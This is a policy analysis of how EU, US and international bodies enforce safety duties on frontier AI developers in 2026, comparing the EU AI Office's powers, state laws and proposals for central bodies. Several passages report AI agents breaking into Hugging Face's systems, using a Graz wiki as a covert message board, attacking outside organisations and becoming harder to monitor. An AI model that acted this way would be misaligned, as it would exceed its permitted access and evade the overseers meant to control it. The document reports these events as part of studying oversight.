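The European Commission is the only regulator of frontier developers' safety duties when they sell models in Europe. Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and requires it to give the work to its AI Office. These powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. By early December the Commission had sent several rounds of questions but had not announced any model evaluations, orders to developers or fines.

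### Four powers, from questions to fines

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not sufficient. A developer may fix a problem faster through talks than in a legal dispute. But the talks leave no public record, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office is resolving problems or doing nothing.

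The first formal power is to request information. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission ask for the documents that providers must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for the answers.

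The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the company's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it can hire independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the evaluators strong formal powers. They can ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and the same access as the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, which makes it harder for a company to prepare for the next test.

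The third power is to request corrective measures, and the European Commission's *Article 93* divides them into three groups:

- The Commission can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the provider's EU representative.
- It can require steps to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern.
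- It can restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model from the market or recall it.

Article 55, which contains the safety duties, is not in the first group, so on a plain reading the Commission needs an evaluation before it can order a developer to make a frontier model safer rather than take it off the market. A regulator that can't test models well will struggle to use the power to order safety changes too.

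A developer can also offer commitments during talks, and the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, where companies often avoid a formal finding that they broke the rules by promising to change their behaviour.

Fines are the last step in enforcement and can reach 3% of worldwide turnover for a large developer. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine only if the Commission finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a corrective measure. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the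 fine.

The Commission needs to open a formal case only if it wants to impose a fine. It can ask questions, run evaluations and request measures without opening a case. In an emergency, it can also order interim measures before opening one, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage. So the absence of a formal case does not explain why the Commission has used only its power to ask questions.

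### The record from August to December

Three reports give different dates for the first information requests, but they are consistent with a single round of letters on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives that date. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP article in The Star, gives 1 September, but the Commission was speaking that day about letters it had already sent.

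Sources differ on what the figure of more than 30 recipients covers. Borak and AFP apply it to the requests as a whole. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises an article by the news site Euractiv, applies it only to questions about copyright. It describes a separate set of safety questions for selected developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which likely explains the difference. If only about 5 to 15 providers worldwide exceed the computing threshold, as Secure Privacy estimated, the Commission probably asked most of the 30 companies little or nothing about frontier safety.

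According to Nemko Digital, the Commission's safety questions covered how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and what physical protection their infrastructure has. They also covered what access developers give outside evaluators, whether developers act on the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been among the first recipients. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an Agence Europe report that the August letters went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission said it was in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 9 October 2026) reports that the Commission then demanded information from both companies after their models attacked outside organisations.

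Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews article, says the AI Office sent the requests because it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. If so, the informal approach had fallen short with two of the most important developers.

According to Uuk, the Commission asked more questions in November. It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, the Commission still had to ask the companies how many incidents there had been.

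On 4 December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to TNW's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal cases in December or January and described a possible legal theory that the incidents showed a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's research exclusion makes that theory uncertain.

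ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been testing frontier models. According to Cornelißen, it had access to Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. But ENISA does not have the AI Office's powers, and a worrying result from its tests would not by itself meet Article 93's requirement for an evaluation under Article 92.

Four months without a fine is normal for the Commission. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in January, it would be moving at roughly the same pace. Christoph adds that the Digital Services Act team was larger and had years of experience in competition cases.

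### How the AI Office finds out about a breach

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The office could not yet compel answers in July, but the duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year.

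A case in Austria shows a similar weakness. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not say when. Cornelißen cites an account that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, so the date would help show whether OpenAI complied.

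The AI Office has other ways to learn of problems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint tool, a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The whistleblower channel may matter most for frontier safety, since an employee can see a failed test or an ignored warning that no customer or outside expert would notice.

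Most of what the AI Office knows still comes from the developers. In their open letter of November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare, such as computation and test results. The signatories included two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

Inspectors could check a declared amount of computation by comparing it with records of chips and cloud services, which is mostly accounting. To check a test result, however, they would have to run the test again, and the outcome depends on the testers' skill and the tools they give the model. A weak team could wrongly conclude that a model cannot break into a network.

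The AI Office has few people for this. Christoph describes the unit that supervises models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even more limited. He cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain is also behind the open letter, so the report and the letter are not independent evidence of a shortage, though Christoph also concludes that the AI Office is short of resources.

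The AI Office's workload has also grown. The EU's 2026 amendments made the Office responsible for AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser to help with testing, which adds expertise but little staff capacity.

### State laws and federal action in the United States

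California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. No penalty appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months.

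New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and would address the problem the open letter raised in Europe if the auditors have enough access and skill.

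The fines are far smaller than the EU's. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue, and the EU's maximum would be 1,500 times as large. A small fine can still be enough when compliance costs little, as with publishing a document or reporting an accident, but it would do little to stop a company from skipping a safeguard that costs $200 million.

The US federal government took the strongest action of the year against a frontier model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Europeans also lost access, and Cornelißen treats the episode as a warning to European businesses that a model can disappear quickly.

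For 19 days, then, Washington did what Article 93 would allow the Commission to do in Europe. But export controls are a poor substitute for a safety standard, because other developers could not learn from the episode which test their own models would have to pass. An executive order in June had also set up a "voluntary framework" for giving the government early access to models, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that officials were withholding the framework's details.

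The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has moved more slowly. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC does not appear to have charged either company by early December.

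The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which includes no AI safety standard. For a first violation, it normally seeks an order to change the conduct, and penalties follow if the company breaks that order. State laws could make this power more useful, because once a developer has published a safety framework under SB 53, the FTC can compare its promises with what the company did.

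### Reports and peer review

UNESCO and the Council of Europe rely on governments to report on themselves. UNESCO can do little about a government that sends nothing.

The Council of Europe's treaty would add a form of peer review, in which each government would report to a conference of the others within two years of joining. That could embarrass a government with no working AI regulator, but the process would be slow. If the four missing ratifications all came in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027, and the first reports might not be due until spring 2029.

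Even if the UNESCO and Council of Europe reporting systems had been fully running when OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems, neither body could have demanded documents from OpenAI, tested its models or fined it. At the next round of reports, other governments could have asked a party what its regulator had done about the incident, but the United States would have had no duty to answer.

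### Why enforcement falls short at each step

The table sets the main shortfalls against the five steps of enforcement.

| Step | Shortfall by early December 2026 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A duty applies | UNESCO's text is voluntary, and too few governments have ratified the Convention | Lack of political will |
| A duty applies | The AI Act may not cover a model that is only in testing | The Act's design as a product law |
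| Somebody detects the breach | The AI Office depends on developers' reports and cannot readily check them | Lack of capacity |
| A competent body decides | The Commission has made no finding about the summer's incidents | Little time so far, legal doubt and lack of capacity |
| A sanction follows | State fines are small | Lack of political will |
| A sanction follows | The EU has large fines but has not used them | Too early to say |
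| Conduct changes | No public evidence that the Commission's questions made any model safer | Weakness at the earlier steps |

A lack of political will is the best explanation where governments could act with few resources but have not. For example, four small signatories could bring the Convention into force by ratifying it, which requires no laboratory and few experts. Limited political will is easier to see in California, where the governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill a year before he signed SB 53.

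The evidence on the EU's willingness to enforce is mixed. Cornelißen reports that on 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. But an official had told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The softer language may reflect timidity, or a wish to avoid losing its first case in court over whether the Act covers laboratory tests, since a defeat would narrow the regulator's powers for years.

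The Commission could avoid at least part of that legal doubt, because Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model with systemic risk that is already on the EU market, whatever the status of the test in which the model misbehaved. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face intrusion, is a commercial product. If the AI Office does not evaluate such a model, lack of capacity is for now a more likely explanation than lack of will, given what is known about its resources. Lack of will becomes the better explanation if the office has the staff to evaluate the model and still does not.

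Overlap explains very little of this. No other regulator competes with the AI Office over the safety of general-purpose models. National authorities have been slow to start, but that matters little here because they mainly supervise other kinds of AI. According to 高, only eight member states had told the Commission about their market surveillance contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. If UNESCO's Recommendation and the Council of Europe's treaty disappeared, the AI Office would have the same staff, the same reports from developers and the same unsettled question about testing.

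No authority has stopped an inquiry because another was already investigating. In October, the FTC and the European Commission were both questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer may soon have to report the same accident in Brussels, New York and California, each with its own deadlines. This adds paperwork but makes accidents harder to hide, because a report filed in one place can reveal that one is missing in another.

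## Whether closer links or a central body would improve enforcement

A developer that has to report one accident in Brussels, New York and California might prefer a single world regulator, but that regulator would not necessarily enforce safety rules any better. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for evidence on this question in the history of other international regimes. They define centralisation as the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade is highly centralised under the WTO, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

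### The case for one central body, and the case against

One argument for a central body is that it could have more authority. Cihon and colleagues describe how negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules, so a strong institution can influence policy well outside its own field. The UN Environment Programme lacks that authority, because environmental treaty bodies don't have to defer to it when their work overlaps. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that climate negotiators wanted to cut. Governments took nearly three decades to resolve the conflict through the Kigali Amendment. This is good evidence that overlap can do harm when rules contradict each other, but the UNESCO, Council of Europe and EU texts don't contradict each other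 in this way.

Efficiency is a better argument for a central body on frontier safety. Separate institutions each need their own secretariat, and poorer governments and civil society groups struggle to keep up with all the meetings and reports. The institutions also compete for the same few machine learning experts. The AI Office is short of people who can test a frontier model, and a shared body could employ a larger team than most governments could afford.

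However, central institutions take a long time to build. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, whereas the round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 parties. The later talks also covered harder subjects, so the difference wasn't due only to the number of countries. But Cihon and colleagues expect talks on a new technology to be especially slow when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know more than governments, and both are true of AI.

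A central body can also be vulnerable to capture, because lobbyists need to win over only one institution. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. They accept that a regime complex is open to capture too, since powerful actors can afford to send people to every forum. A central body may also keep its old procedures after the problem has changed, as the International Labour Organization's trouble reforming itself in the 1990s illustrates. A weak central body might even block better efforts, because governments could say that an existing institution already covered the subject.

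The hardest problem is the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement left out most binding obligations so that the American president could join without Senate approval. The United States still withdrew later, after every other member had accepted the weaker terms. The Council of Europe made a similar concession on private companies in its AI convention, which the United States has so far signed but not ratified.

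Cihon and colleagues think forum-shopping can be useful as well as harmful. Campaigners frustrated by slow talks on landmines in one forum helped create another, which produced the Ottawa Treaty banning the weapons. A central body that prevented forum-shopping would also remove this way around a deadlock.

They conclude that a well-designed central body could help, but that a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Their examples illustrate the trade-offs but do not show how often each outcome occurs. They also concede that the WTO, the IMF and the World Bank may owe their authority more to American support than to their structure, so the problem may be geopolitical rather than structural. The enforcement record so far fits that explanation. A central body could employ more testers, but it could not make an unwilling government act on the results.

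### What defenders of a decentralized order concede

In 2023 OpenAI's co-founders proposed a body for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that no single institution could do everything AI requires, because studying the science, widening access and limiting military use may each need different members. A decentralized order can also start with non-binding norms while treaties on many AI issues are still out of reach.

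The Carnegie Endowment paper concedes that without a lead institution there will be incoherence, gaps and duplication, which make governments harder to hold to account. It also acknowledges that dissatisfied countries will find it easier to forum-shop or found rival bodies, particularly when the United States and China are adversaries. Its remedies are shared principles and wider participation, such as Britain's invitation to China to attend the 2023 AI Safety Summit. These might reduce rivalry, but they don't give anyone the power to inspect a model.

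In the Brookings Institution paper *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) compare good AI governance to the internet, where traffic can take another route if one fails. They think overlapping efforts provide natural experiments and a central structure would be slower. They also give an example of institutions reducing overlap on their own. In 2024 the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, which shared members and experts, combined their work in a partnership of 44 governments.

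Kerry and colleagues concede that divergent national rules can enable a race to the bottom or let companies exploit the differences. They also admit that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet after its weaknesses became apparent. This weakens the internet as a model for frontier safety, because nobody can secure weights that have already leaked.

The two papers' argument for redundancy works better for testing than for legal authority, because a second team may notice a danger that the first one missed, but a second institution without powers adds no authority. Both papers also defend decentralized governance of AI as a whole, and their case is weaker for frontier safety alone.

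### Four links between existing bodies

**Mutual recognition of safety reports** would let one authority rely on another's assessment of a model. Kerry and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to recognise each other's work. Britain, the United States, South Korea, Canada and France had set up or announced such institutes by early 2025, and the EU's AI Office and Singapore also took part in their network. Recognition would ease the shortage of testers, but it would remove some of the redundancy that Kerry and colleagues value. If each institute had a 40% chance of missing a dangerous capability, the chance that two independent tests would both miss it would be 16%, but it would remain 40% if the second institute accepted the first one's report instead of testing the model itself.

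Real teams use similar methods and tend to miss the same things, so a second test helps less than it would if their errors were independent. The institutes could instead divide the work, with one testing whether a model helps users make biological weapons and another testing whether it helps with cyberattacks. This would require fewer staff, and countries would not have to promise to accept everything another country approved. A foreign institute's report would still carry no penalty. The AI Office would need its own evaluation under Article 92 before ordering a developer to reduce a systemic risk, although it could perhaps hire the foreign testers as independent experts.

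Shared incident alerts would help with detection, and events in 2026 provide some evidence for this. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its records and found break-ins dating back to April. If developers had shared near misses sooner, others might have checked whether their own test environments were isolated. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the secretary-general wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

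But authorities can pass on only what they know. In the Hugging Face case, an alert system among governments would not have helped if no government had known about the incident before OpenAI's blog post. Such a system therefore needs a reporting duty that covers internal tests, and some penalty for failing to report. It would still not settle who decides whether an incident broke a rule.

**Common technical standards** would reduce vagueness. If the Convention's parties agreed on how to test for a particular danger, a government would find it harder to claim that a duty qualified by "where appropriate" never applied. Standards would also make recognition safer, because two institutes could compare results from the same procedure. Kerry and colleagues count 59 countries already on the main international committee for AI standards, which had published 21 standards and was working on eight more.

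A standard written for ordinary AI products may barely cover a model that can break into a network, though, and by the time a slow committee finishes a test, models may have become too capable for it to be useful. A standard also does not bind a company until a law or contract requires it, and even then someone must check the results.

**Deference** means a rule that one body gives way to another. It would have helped with hydrofluorocarbons, where somebody needed to decide whether the ozone rule or the climate goal took priority. It would also make breaches easier to identify, since a company could not defend itself by citing another institution's rule. The EU already has such an arrangement with the Council of Europe, under which EU rules govern relations between EU members.

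Extending deference to frontier safety would currently bring little benefit, because no other body competes with the AI Office. It could do harm if regulators deferred to a body that was lenient or never inspected anyone. Deference would be useful if it were limited to facts. Regulators could accept a shared testing team's findings on what a model can do, while each kept its own power to decide whether to allow the model.

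### Self-interest and access to markets

Keohane and Victor described four situations in which cooperation can hold without a world government: first-mover advantage, co-benefits, exclusion from benefits and small-group reciprocity. Co-benefits already support some cooperation on frontier AI safety. A developer that guards its weights against theft protects its most valuable asset, and a model that behaves predictably is easier to sell to a bank. Companies gain less from preventing harm to people who are not their customers, such as the victims of a biological attack.

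First-mover advantage often works against safety, because a company can win customers by releasing a stronger model while its rivals are still testing. But a company can also gain by helping to write the rules early. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called in June for an American-led coalition to set AI standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). In September, AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies were planning a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers. FINRA's sanctions are effective because American law requires most brokers to belong to it. Without a similar law for AI developers, a company that disliked a ruling could leave the body.

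The shipping treaty MARPOL relied on excluding violators from benefits, as its members could bar ships that broke its rules from major ports. French President Emmanuel Macron proposed something similar in November, arguing that only those who agree to the principles of the Paris Call should have access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

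The EU can already remove a model from its own market, so closer links would help by getting other countries to act with it. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of losing the EU market for a year made breaking the rules as expensive as complying. If a group of countries with twice the EU's share of the developer's revenue acted together, a year's exclusion would cost $8 billion instead of $4 billion, and a 2.5% chance would have the same effect. Joint exclusion could therefore partly make up for a regulator that rarely catches violations.

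A condition on market access could also cover conduct that the AI Act may miss. Governments could admit only developers that apply certain safeguards to all their models, including those in testing. The Paris Call's promise of shutdown mechanisms already covers training and internal use, but a court would need much more precise wording to enforce it.

MARPOL's success depended on ports being able to turn away ships that broke its rules without much harm to themselves. Europe could tolerate barring one AI developer if several others sold comparable models, but barring all the leading American developers would hurt European hospitals and businesses. The threat would therefore be less credible if the whole industry broke the rule together. Trade law could also be an obstacle, since governments have avoided trade measures in environmental treaties for fear of conflict with WTO rules.

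The analogy between banning an AI model and turning away an oil tanker is weakest for open-weight models, because people can still download them after a ban, whereas a tanker has to dock somewhere to unload. Turning a tanker away also keeps its oil out of the harbour, but a banned model can still attack a country's networks from abroad.

### Access to chips

Controls on chips could take effect earlier, because a developer needs chips before it can train a model. Cihon and colleagues note that the supply of computing power is highly concentrated and that regulating it would affect almost every use of AI. A condition on chips could therefore cover even a laboratory that never sells its model.

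But only a few governments could impose such a condition, and the United States is the most important of them. Imposing it on American developers would depend largely on Washington, which has rejected international control. Washington has already restricted China's access to the most advanced chips for strategic reasons. Because these restrictions apply whether or not China follows safety rules, they give it no reason to do so. They would become an incentive only if Washington offered to relax them in return for verified safety measures, which would conflict with its aim of slowing a military rival. Kerry and colleagues also point out that, despite the controls, DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that was competitive with leading American ones on some benchmarks.

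Chips can also be a reward. At a summit in Barbados in November, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI processors for countries that lack them, Xinhua reports. Access to a pool could depend on following safety rules, but companies don't build frontier models in the countries that would need it.

### Whether small numbers make reciprocity workable

Reciprocity requires a small number of identifiable players, which frontier AI has. Perhaps 5 to 15 developers are above the EU's computing threshold, and the most important are in the United States and China. In this respect, frontier AI looks more like the fur seal treaty than like climate policy.

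Players must also be able to see a breach in time to respond. Suppose skipping safety tests is worth $50 million a month to a developer until its rivals find out, and their response then costs it $240 million. Cheating is profitable if it goes unnoticed for five months, but not if rivals find out within four. Anthropic took about three months or more to discover its April break-in, even though it was not trying to hide anything. A developer that was hiding its conduct could probably go undetected for longer.

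Responding to violations is also difficult. A country can put pressure on a trading partner that breaks a promise by imposing a tariff, but a developer that responds to a skipped safety test by skipping its own makes everyone less safe, including itself. Participants would need to withdraw something else, such as access to shared security research or to one another's markets.

Victor and Keohane found that reciprocity works better in small steps. The United States and China could start by notifying each other of serious incidents, each continuing only as long as the other did, and move on to joint tests if that worked. A false or missing notice would do limited damage at that stage. This seems more workable than a treaty that both would have to trust from the first day, but it would do little about a dangerous release in the meantime.

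Canada has tried to start such a conversation with China. Prime Minister Mark Carney met President Xi Jinping on 17 November, and EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that he proposed monitoring methods and shared lessons from AI incidents. The Canadian account of the meeting recorded an agreement to strengthen cooperation but named no mechanism or timetable.

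### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Carney's larger proposal is an international AI body similar to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial standards. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, a few days after raising AI safety with other G20 countries. He said the board would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

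A technology board that tested AI models would go well beyond the Financial Stability Board, the body it would be based on. The Financial Stability Board does not license individual banks and cannot legally compel its members, so its influence depends on national regulators. Testing would address the AI Office's most obvious weakness, which is that it cannot check what developers declare. But if the technology board found a model unsafe, a national authority or the EU would still have to stop the release. If developers could choose whether to submit a model, the board might never see the most worrying ones.

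In September, Canada joined some twenty other governments in an appeal for mandatory testing of frontier AI that also raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

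In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States vetoed it in the G7 the following year, and talks moved to the OECD. The proposal became the Global Partnership on AI, which brought experts together but could not regulate developers. If Canada needs every G7 government to agree, the new board could also end up without the power to regulate. Starting with willing countries would avoid a veto, but the board would then need developers to cooperate voluntarily, or members with markets large enough to compel them.

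The board was still a proposal on 3 December, when Solomon told reporters that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

### The UN call for a framework within a year

On 23 November, at the close of the summit in Barbados, Guterres called on governments to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" and to develop it within a year. According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

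These contents would fill gaps in the UNESCO Recommendation and the Council of Europe's Convention, neither of which sets a test for frontier models. The UN could also reach governments that other forums leave out. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

But the framework is a request to governments, which have not yet agreed to negotiate a binding text. A year is short even for easier subjects, and the Kyoto Protocol took eleven years from the start of negotiations to entry into force. Governments could meet the deadline with a non-binding declaration, which would not need ratification. A treaty with independent inspectors would take longer and would need the consent of the countries where the inspectors would work.

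Oversight could be independent even if not every state took part. The UN might agree on a common test, and willing governments could then make passing it a condition of selling in their markets, without waiting for the last reluctant state. Guterres will not be in office to negotiate this, since his term ends on 31 December.
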